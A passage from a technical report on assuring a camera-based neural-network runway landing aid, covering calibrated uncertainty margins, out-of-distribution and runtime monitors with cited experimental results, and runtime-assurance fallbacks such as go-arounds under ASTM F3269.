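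u + (b/ξ)·((s/α)^ξ − 1),

where b sets the scale of the largest errors and ξ sets how slowly they become rarer. Suppose 5 per cent of scores exceed 3 pixels and b is 0.5. For α = 1 in 100,000, the margin is about 9.7 pixels if ξ is 0.1 and about 23 pixels if ξ is 0.3. Telling the two values apart takes many large errors, so Pasche and colleagues prefer to use the upper end of a confidence interval.

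*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) applies its method to flood forecasting. According to the paper, the method's guarantee requires certain assumptions and holds only in the limit of large samples. Those assumptions may suit river levels better than runway images. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway can be wrong by hundreds of pixels, and nobody could predict that from the pattern of its ordinary 4-pixel errors.

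### Coverage when conditions change

Researchers have worked out how much coverage a change in conditions can cost. They measure the change by the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, then

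coverage ≥ 1 − α − d,

a bound that *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that also allows the calibration cases to differ from each other and to depend on each other.

Comparing the distributions of errors, rather than of images, is enough. If the grass turns brown but the distribution of the network's errors stays the same, d is zero and no coverage is lost. Barber and colleagues emphasise that this can make the bound much tighter.

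At the failure rates aviation requires, however, even a tiny shift matters. With α at 1 in 100,000 and d at 1 in 1,000, the bound allows 101 failures in 100,000 approaches, about a hundred times the target. That is the worst case, but a developer could not count on fewer failures without measuring them. If snow makes the errors completely different, d is close to 1 and the bound provides no useful guarantee.

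There are several published corrections:

- Reweighting the calibration cases. If haze affects 1 per cent of calibration approaches but 20 per cent of those in service, each hazy case counts 20 times and each clear case about 0.8 times. About ten hazy approaches out of 999 then carry a fifth of the weight. The relation between images and true corners must stay the same, and the developer must know the weights. No weight can make up for a condition with no calibration cases at all.
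- Giving recent cases more weight. In tests by Barber and colleagues on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for long periods, while a weighted version stayed close to it. But if each case counts 1 per cent less than the one after it, the weights add up to at most 99, and the method cannot support an error level below 1 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for fixed weights.
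- Widening the margins to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The developer has to choose the distance before knowing what will change.
- Adjusting α in service, according to how often recent margins failed. This requires the true corner positions soon after each landing, and it corrects the margins only after some have failed.
- Estimating the loss from unlabelled images, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* proposes, because the total variation distance is impractical to estimate directly. The images have to come from the new conditions.

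These corrections can help when conditions drift gradually or their mix changes in a known way, but they cannot protect the first aircraft to encounter a condition that nobody has recorded or allowed for.

### Conformal boxes around runways

Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the preliminary task of drawing a box around the runway. The next stage crops the image to this box, so a box that cuts off corners can ruin the position estimate. They trained two detectors, small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD and tested them on 2,315 real and synthetic images.

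YOLOv5 scored 96.9 out of 100 on the usual measure, which requires only that the predicted box around the runway sufficiently overlap the true one. Its score fell to 0.8 when Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway. They then moved each side of the box outwards by a margin based on the calibration errors, either a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box's size. With fixed margins, the stricter score rose to 56.9.

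Zouzou and colleagues set an error level of 30 per cent and divided it equally among the four sides of the box. The expanded boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, against a target of 70 per cent. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels. They attribute the excess over the target to the division by four, which assumes the worst case, where no two sides ever fail on the same image.

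The method's guarantee held, but an aid that may cut off part of the runway on three images in ten is far from usable. An overall error level of 1 in 100,000 would require a level of 1 in 400,000 for each side, and so at least 399,999 calibration cases. Calibrating on all 2,315 test images would support an overall level no lower than about 0.17 per cent. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of real and synthetic images, not to real images alone.

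### Checking the corners against each other

Valentin and colleagues trained networks to predict the four corners of a runway, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. They used 10,093 LARD images for training and 1,261 for validation, cropped around the runway to 224 by 224 pixels. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and all ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The uncertainty margins were slightly too narrow, and Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

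They then added a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver with more signals than it needs to find its position can test whether they are consistent. Similarly, four corners supply eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The check has four steps:

1. Find the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
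2. Calculate where the real corners would appear in the image from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the total is too large.

If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the total T follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and the chance of exceeding a threshold t is exp(−t/2). A false-alarm rate of one image in 1,000 gives a threshold of 13.8. The printed algorithm compares a probability density with the threshold, which would reject the best-fitting images. The accompanying text describes the test correctly.

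The check depends on good calibration. If the true errors are 20 per cent larger than predicted, the false-alarm rate at that threshold rises about eightfold, to one image in 120. Margins that are too wide reduce false alarms but also make the check less sensitive to real faults.

To test it, Valentin and colleagues simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position fits the resulting shape, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal images. They tested no other type of fault.

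The check misses faults that leave the runway's shape intact. If an airport has two identical parallel runways 230 metres apart and the network finds the corners of the wrong one, the corners fit perfectly but the estimated position is wrong by 230 metres. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated. The check would also accept a closed runway, because the crosses that mark it as closed do not move the corners.

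### Margins for a finished network

Klushyn and colleagues added margins to an already trained network without changing its answers. This is attractive in aviation, where changing an approved network could mean testing it again. Their data set has more than a million real images from landings at several airports, by day and night, and they set aside 5 per cent of it for calibration. Extra outputs predict an ellipse around each corner. The ellipses are then rescaled, with one factor for each type of corner, to match the errors on the calibration images.

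On the landing images, the calibrated ellipses contained the true corners about as often as they should. Klushyn and colleagues also tested the method on locating people's joints in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The normal distribution fitted those errors poorly because large ones were too common. For the smaller of two versions of one network, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 5.8 percentage points with a normal distribution and 0.2 with a Student-t distribution, which allows for more large errors.

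They measured that gap at coverage levels from 1 to 99 per cent, so we can infer little from it about errors that occur once in 100,000 cases. Estimates of how often such extreme errors occur can differ by a factor of about a thousand, depending on the assumed distribution. In two dimensions, an error beyond five standard deviations occurs about 4 times in a million under a normal distribution, but about 4 times in a thousand under a Student-t distribution with the same variance and five degrees of freedom.

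The margins also became less accurate when Klushyn and colleagues converted them from pixels into an uncertainty in the aircraft's position. The conversion uses a linear approximation of the camera geometry, which fails at long range, and assumes the camera's mounting and lens are exactly as recorded.

The most relevant result comes from a set of foggy images from Charlotte, North Carolina, which differed from the training data. The network failed on several frames, and its uncertainty ellipses did not consistently grow to reflect this. This matters because the aircraft's navigation filter weights each sensor by its stated accuracy. If the camera reports a standard deviation of 2 metres and another sensor reports 4 metres, the filter gives the camera 80 per cent of the weight. If the camera's position estimate is wrong by 50 metres in fog but it still reports 2 metres, the combined position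 is wrong by 40 metres, even if the other sensor is exactly right.

### What a calibrated number says about unforeseen inputs

A calibrated margin of 99 per cent means that, over many images like those in the calibration set, 99 in 100 such margins contain the true corner. That probability does not apply to images taken in conditions missing from the set. The foggy frames from Charlotte therefore do not contradict the good calibration results, which did not cover fog.

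Checking calibration in service would not easily reveal the problem either. Suppose one approach in 1,000 falls outside the envelope and the 99 per cent margins fail on every one of them. Overall coverage drops from 99 to 98.9 per cent, which an airline could easily mistake for chance variation.

Ensembles and dropout have a better chance of reacting to a new condition, but the size of the disagreement between their predictions is not guaranteed to reflect the size of the error. The integrity check is more promising in one respect, because it relies on the shape of the runway, which is the same in any weather and does not come from the training data. It can therefore catch some errors with unforeseen causes, if they distort the estimated shape.

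Developers can reasonably use calibrated margins to weight corners and sensors inside the envelope, where the margins also help keep p_in low. They should not use the margins to estimate m, the share of dangerous outputs outside the envelope that the monitor misses, because they would have to assume that the margins widen in conditions for which nobody has calibrated them.

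## Detecting inputs outside the envelope in flight

Under the illustrative failure-rate budget, a runtime monitor may miss at most one in 40 of the dangerous outputs produced outside the operating envelope. Calibrated margins cannot guarantee that, so developers need monitors with other ways to detect unfamiliar conditions or the network's failures in them. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to monitor the operational design domain and to detect out-of-distribution inputs, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

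### What each type of monitor reads

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the information they use. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits, usually through sensors other than the camera. Its rules are simple, so engineers can verify it like conventional software. An OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. An OMS monitor checks how the network processed the image, using data such as its internal values, confidence scores and outputs. The first two can reject an image before the network runs, while an OMS monitor can reject it only after the network has at least partly processed it.

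| Monitor | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | An approach 6 degrees to one side of the runway | Condensation on the lens, with every measured value within limits |
| OOD | An image washed out by glare | An adversarial image, with changes too slight to see |
| OMS | Four corners that fit no possible camera position | A closed runway whose corners the network finds correctly |

Most published "OOD detectors" read the network's internal values, so Dario and colleagues classify them as OMS monitors. An unusual internal value may result from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish these two causes.

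Even a perfect OMS monitor would accept the closed runway. An ODD monitor would need the airport's closure notice to reject it, and an OOD monitor would have to recognise the painted crosses, which requires interpreting the content of images. Cima and colleagues warn that a monitor able to do this may be as hard to assure as the network it supervises. They suggest that developers could then build a more reliable system by adding the extra complexity to the network itself.

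*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "OOD" more broadly and gives three examples for a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. Because usage varies, buyers should ask what a supplier means by "OOD detection".

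### How detectors compute a score

Most detectors reduce an image to one or a few numbers and compare them with thresholds. The simplest use properties of the picture. Torens and colleagues compute its average brightness, its colour saturation, the share of pixels at sharp edges, and its entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. A uniformly grey picture has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has the maximum of 8. Cima and colleagues note that developers can also compute such properties for separate parts of the picture. This would help the landing aid at three miles, where a cloud shadow over the runway barely changes the average brightness of the whole image.

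**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If developers train it only on runway images, it should rebuild other images badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so small but important details have little effect on it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ordinary images have an error of 0.001, and painted crosses cover one pixel in 2,000. If the autoencoder rebuilds the runway without the crosses and is wrong by 0.5 at each of those pixels, the error rises by only an eighth.

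**Distance in feature space.** Let h be the list of values in one of the network's last layers. Developers record the average list μ for each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the values vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is based on

min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The score measures each difference relative to its usual spread. If two values vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while the same difference in the second adds 0.25.

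Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned the features that would separate the new input from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal values for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

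**Energy.** A classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its class scores vⱼ, but the energy score also depends on their size. It uses the quantity

ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ),

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose that runways in the training data typically get scores of 16 for "runway" and 11 for "taxiway", while a motorway gets 6 and 1. The network's confidence is 99.3 per cent in both cases, but the energy quantity is about 16 for the runways and 6 for the motorway. In practice the separation is often much less clear. Li and colleagues tested energy and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

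**Activation ranges.** Developers can record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a layer reaches on the training data. The monitor then rejects any input that produces a value outside these ranges. If a neuron's values cluster around 0 and 10, a single range would also accept 5, so developers usually group the training examples and record narrower ranges for each group.

A single training image that the network gets wrong can stretch a box considerably. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend leaving such images out when building the boxes. In their tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

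### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on the task of drawing a box around the runway. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on their 6,410 synthetic images and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They kept all images of each runway in the same set, because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

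The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some outside the ODD. The team counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. They counted an image as an error if it had any missed runway or false detection.

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's recorded position and angles against the 2024 limits, but not the weather.
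- The OOD monitor computed brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor used activation ranges from the last layer before the output, based only on correct detections in training.

The network reportedly made errors on 20.2 per cent of the test images, but it found only 78.1 per cent of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies errors on at least 21.9 per cent, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The first three columns of results below are percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

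| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

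Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as its members' separate catches added together. Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than chance on this test set. The OMS monitor did about twice as well as chance, catching 20 per cent of the errors while rejecting 11 per cent of the images.

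The network happened to perform almost as well outside the ODD's limits as inside them, with errors on 22 per cent of images compared with 20 per cent. The ODD monitor is meant to enforce those limits, so its result does not mean that it worked badly.

In a second experiment, the team distorted every test image in five ways at three levels of severity, producing 33,180 images. The ODD monitor could not detect any of the distortions, because the recorded positions and angles stayed the same. Each cell below gives the percentage of all images at small, medium and large severity.

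| Distortion | Errors without a monitor | Errors missed by OOD monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor | Errors missed by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 4 / 1 / 0 | 57 / 54 / 40 | 22 / 32 / 40 |
| Defocus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 17 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 58 / 38 | 19 / 33 / 49 |
| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 15 / 6 / 1 | 31 / 59 / 67 | 19 / 20 / 21 |
| Frosted blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 22 / 33 / 12 | 14 / 13 / 43 | 22 / 33 / 32 |
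| Random noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 68 / 40 / 18 | 28 / 56 / 77 |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor caught every error the network made on the noisiest images because it rejected every image. In the heaviest fog it rejected 95 per cent of images, although the network was right on 71 per cent of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare.

The result for frosted blur is more worrying. At medium severity, the blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent of images, the same share as without any distortion. The blur did not make any of the four properties look unusual. The OMS monitor also did poorly on distorted images, catching only 6 per cent of the errors in the noisiest ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

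### Looking for people on a landing site

Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested monitors in flight. The monitors are intended for an air taxi that uses a downward-facing camera to check for people before it lands. The tests used a six-rotor drone instead of an air taxi and mannequins instead of people. The network, YOLOv7-tiny, was trained on a public collection of aerial images and on pictures from earlier flights.

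The team's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and set areas of the airfield at Cochstedt in Germany. The first monitor checked the height by subtracting the ground elevation on a stored map from the satellite navigation altitude. A second monitor computed the four image properties. A switch marked the network's results as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks passed.

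In October 2022 the drone made 12 flights and took 6,993 images. On six of the flights the team deliberately exceeded the ODD, by flying at 10, 15 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand:

| | All images | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 74% | 96% |
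| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 51% | 87% |

The ODD limits mattered far more here than in the runway experiment, probably because the team flew so far beyond them. At 80 metres, a person covers about a quarter as many pixels as at 40. But the network missed 13 per cent of the mannequins even inside the ODD, where the ODD monitor would raise no alert. An air taxi could compare several images before landing, though a person who blends into the background in one image may also do so in the next.

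On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Height, speed and camera angle were within limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on other flights, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, whereas it was at least 0.1 on untaped flights within the ODD. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated the taped flight from those flights.

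That result is good, but it covers only one severe blur over one airfield. The frosted blur in the runway experiment suggests that milder blurs could be much harder to detect. The DLR team also left out some features that a certified system would need, such as separate computers for the network and its monitors, and had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

### An unfamiliar image can still get the right answer

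Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a rough proxy for detecting errors. They illustrate this with a network that classifies small photographs with 93.7 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent when they doubled the brightness of the images, 55.2 per cent when they tripled it and 37.9 per cent when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point at which the images become OOD. A monitor that rejected every image with doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

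The team simulated a perfect OOD detector by using each image's known origin to accept every familiar image and reject every unfamiliar one. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new types of object, distorted images or adversarial images. Even with new types of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of all the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more in the tests with distorted and adversarial images.

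Which monitor ranks first also depends on the measure. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one based on activation ranges caught the most errors but was not the best at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

For the illustrative landing aid, a perfect detector of approaches outside the envelope would leave only the 5 dangerous outputs per million approaches that occur inside it. That rate would meet a target of 10 per million, but not a target of one in 10 million.

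Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. This is easy with labelled images, and developers should do it. They cannot do it for conditions they have no images of, so a check for unfamiliar inputs remains useful. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor caught far more errors than the OMS monitor on most of the distorted images.

### When OOD detection can be learned

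A detector has to learn to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones using only familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable for a class of problems if a single procedure converges to the best achievable result on every problem in the class as the number of training examples grows.

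They prove that no procedure can do this for all possible problems. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose ordinary service produces some hazy images, and unanticipated smoke produces others that look identical. Whether a detector should reject such images depends on how common the smoke is, which cannot be determined from the training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when no input belongs to both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between them. For example, if the training images have brightness values of 0.2 and 0.4, an image at 0.3 could be familiar or could come from a new condition.

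Detection can be learned if every familiar input is more than some known distance τ from every unfamiliar one. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar region also has a limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri show that developers can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs.

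The number of examples needed to cover a space grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and an image has millions of dimensions. If τ is 0.1, five well-placed examples cover a line of length 1. A six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which could represent the landing aid's six geometric quantities, needs at least 190,000.

The two papers differ in emphasis. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere, though they show that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may work in practice because real data are less difficult than the theory's worst cases.

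Neither result helps much with the closed runway. A change in lighting can alter the pixels more than painted crosses do, so no pixel distance τ separates closed runways from open ones. A network's internal values might separate them, but only if the network has learned to represent the crosses.

A more accurate model of the training data would not necessarily help either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. The values 1.5 and −1.5 are equally common among familiar inputs. But if both groups occur equally often, 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −1.5 is about 150 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. A detector that scores inputs only by how common they are among familiar inputs has to treat the two values alike.

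### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alerts if the conditions it looks for are rare. Consider a million approaches with the landing aid, of which 1,000 are outside the envelope, as in the illustrative budget. Suppose the monitor raises an alert on 97.5 per cent of those and on 1 per cent of the rest:

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.975 = 975

false alerts = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

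share of alerts that are real = 975 / (975 + 9,990) ≈ 9 per cent.

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one approach in 1,000.

AUROC, the usual measure of detectors, hides this problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. A monitor with only this one setting would have an AUROC of 0.98, which looks excellent. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends measures based on precision, the share of alerts that are real.

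An alert is still informative because it raises the chance that the approach is outside the envelope from one in 1,000 to about one in 11. Whether the aircraft should act on every alert depends on how risky the fallback is. If it did, one approach in 91 in this example would end on the fallback. One in five approaches outside the envelope gives a dangerous output, so the monitor would prevent about 195 dangerous outputs, or one for every 56 alerts.

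The 1 per cent limit on false alarms must also apply to whole approaches, each about 2,400 frames long. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the monitor could raise only one in about 240,000 frames. They are not independent, so the limit is easier to meet. Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row before an alert, but this delays the alert, and a brief fault may end before the monitor reports it.

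For comparison, the OMS monitor in the runway experiment rejected 8 per cent of the images that the network had handled correctly, the lowest rate of the three monitors.

### Anomalies that nobody supplied

Developers can improve a detector by showing it examples of what to reject, but it may then learn to reject only those examples and similar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes.

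Choosing which internal values to monitor based on one kind of unfamiliar input can make a monitor worse at detecting others. Li and colleagues selected the combinations of values that best detected one set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on that set but worsened it on others. A landing-aid monitor tuned on snow and haze could become less sensitive to a new type of runway lighting.

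Ordinary test results do not reveal this weakness if the same types of anomaly appear in both tuning and testing. Developers can instead hold out whole types:

1. Sort the available anomalies by cause, such as haze, snow, low sun, dirty lenses and closed runways. Keep close relatives such as haze and fog together.
2. Leave out one group, and use the others to choose the features, train the monitor and set its threshold.
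3. Measure the share of dangerous outputs that the monitor misses in the group left out.
4. Repeat this for every group, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Guérin and colleagues describe an earlier version of this test, in which researchers removed some object classes from the training data and used them as the unfamiliar inputs.

In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor had not been tuned on any distortion. At medium severity, it caught an average of 94 per cent of the errors in bright, defocused, foggy and noisy images, but only 16 per cent of the errors in images with frosted blur. A team that tested only the first four distortions would have had no reason to expect the low figure for frosted blur.

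Holding out types does not make the sample of types any larger. A monitor that passes on all five could still fail on up to 45 per cent of types, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes that the five are a random sample of the types the aircraft will encounter, but they are only the ones somebody thought of.

One reply to the objection that monitors will miss unforeseen anomalies is that developers can fit a monitor to normal data alone, as Dario and colleagues did, so that it doesn't specialise in a particular anomaly. But somebody still has to choose what the monitor measures. The four image properties were a reasonable choice, but frosted blur barely changed them, so a monitor that relies on them could miss it.

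Another reply is that many different causes affect the picture in the same few ways. Tape, ice, insects and condensation on a lens can all remove sharp edges, so a monitor that checks for edges may detect a problem whose cause nobody listed. This is the best argument for simple image checks, though it applies only to causes that visibly degrade the picture.

Developers can also start from networks that other teams have trained on very large and varied image collections, because these networks learn more features that might reveal an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but even the largest network they tested left an error of more than 5 per cent on the hardest set. That was with a simple classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real monitor would not have.

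Finally, developers can try to make the network perform well in unfamiliar conditions instead of detecting them. Li and colleagues think this is often the better aim for mild changes such as noise. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence outputs for a collection of odd images, it became better at detecting most new types of object, but its accuracy on distorted images of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent.

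A cautious developer would therefore estimate m from the worst held-out result, not the average. If the landing aid's monitor missed 84 per cent of dangerous outputs, as the OOD monitor did with errors in frosted blur, the illustrative budget would hold only if such conditions affected at most about one approach in 34,000.

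## Switching to a fallback

An alert from a monitor prevents harm only if something safer takes over in time. In a runtime assurance architecture, the monitor checks a function that engineers do not fully trust and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft becomes unsafe. This approach suits learned components because engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor and backup, which should be simpler than the network, and leave the network itself unproved.

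### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early form of runtime assurance, called Simplex, in the 1990s. They wanted to try out new control software on a running system, so they paired it with a simpler controller they already trusted. The new software stayed in control only while the simpler controller could still recover from the new software's actions.

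*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) explains that aircraft designers already used parts of this idea. In one traditional design, a monitor disconnects a faulty function but does not replace it. In another, a backup takes over, but the main function has to detect its own failure. Neural networks are poor at detecting their own failures, so runtime assurance combines a separate monitor with a backup.

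The standards body ASTM International turned the approach into an aviation standard, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes five parts:

1. The complex function, such as the landing aid's network and solver, normally supplies the output.
2. An input manager checks that incoming data are valid and consistent before the trusted parts use them.
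3. A safety monitor compares the function's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
4. A switch passes on the output of exactly one source.
5. A recovery function takes over when the monitor selects it, and may use only data that have passed the input manager's checks or come from an assured source.

ASTM wrote the practice for drones but expects that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. A person can serve as either the complex function or the recovery function.

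The trigger threshold lies inside the wider predefined bounds. Recovery begins when the aircraft crosses the threshold, and the runtime assurance has failed if the aircraft crosses the bounds. A successful recovery either keeps the aircraft safely between the two limits or brings it back within the threshold, where the monitor may restore the complex function.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. Let Mⱼ be the set of states in which monitor j demonstrably detects misbehaviour, and Rᵢ the set in which recovery function i demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe. The coverage is

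(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

and designers must confine the system to it. This is a demanding rule for unanticipated inputs, because nobody can demonstrate in advance that an image monitor will detect a condition that nobody has thought of. A monitor that checks the aircraft's behaviour can do better. If it detects every departure from the approach path, it covers departures with unforeseen causes too.

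Runtime assurance might also ease the limit on assurance levels. Fenn and colleagues describe the usual allocation for a level A function, in which the monitor, switch and backup meet level A and the complex function, here the network, needs only level C. But the monitor must then detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. Developers may claim the reduction only once in a design. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could protect the monitor, but they doubt that developers can yet bring a network to level C or detect all its failures. The illustrative monitor, which misses one dangerous output in 40, would meet the failure-rate budget but not the requirement to detect every failure.

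### The last recoverable state

A backup can recover only from some states, so the switch has to act before the aircraft leaves them. For a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away, the main limit is height. Suppose the aircraft is sinking at speed v when a fault begins. It keeps sinking for a delay t, then accelerates upwards at a constant rate a. The descent stops after a further v/a seconds, during which the average sink rate is v/2. To stay at least h₀ above the ground, the aircraft needs a height of

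h = v·t + v²/(2a) + h₀

when the fault begins.

At 130 knots on a 3-degree path, the landing aid's aircraft sinks at about 3.5 metres per second. With an upward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a clearance of 10 metres, the results are:

| Sink rate | Delay | Lowest recoverable height |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | 3 s | 27 m |
| 3.5 m/s | 5 s | 34 m |
| 7 m/s | 3 s | 56 m |
| 7 m/s | 5 s | 70 m |

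In the last two rows, a bad position estimate has made the autopilot descend twice as fast. ASTM notes that thresholds that vary with the state in this way must be recalculated continually and may need an extra margin.

The delay before a fallback takes effect includes the time to detect the fault, choose a recovery function, start it and switch to it. ASTM requires designers to account for each of these. For the landing aid, the delay also includes the time the engines take to deliver climb power. Waiting for 30 suspicious frames before raising an alert would add one second to the delay, during which the aircraft would descend another 3.5 metres.

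The landing aid's 2026 envelope ends 280 metres before the threshold, where an aircraft on a 3-degree path is about 30 metres up. With a delay of 3 seconds, a go-around is possible throughout the envelope, with about a second to spare, but with a delay of 5 seconds, it is no longer possible in the last second or so of the envelope. The 2024 envelope continues down to a height of about 8 metres, so even with the shorter delay, the aircraft would spend more than 5 seconds in the envelope while too low to go around.

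Every landing crosses this boundary, so the monitor cannot trigger a go-around whenever an aircraft reaches it. Something must instead confirm the aircraft's position by that point. Conventional instrument approaches have a similar rule. At the decision height, often 200 feet (61 metres), the pilots must see the runway or go around. An aircraft over the runway can usually go around safely even if its wheels touch, but if the landing aid has given the wrong position, the aircraft may not be over the runway. The height measurement should therefore come from a radio altimeter, which measures distance to the ground directly, and not from the camera.

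### Fallbacks for the landing aid

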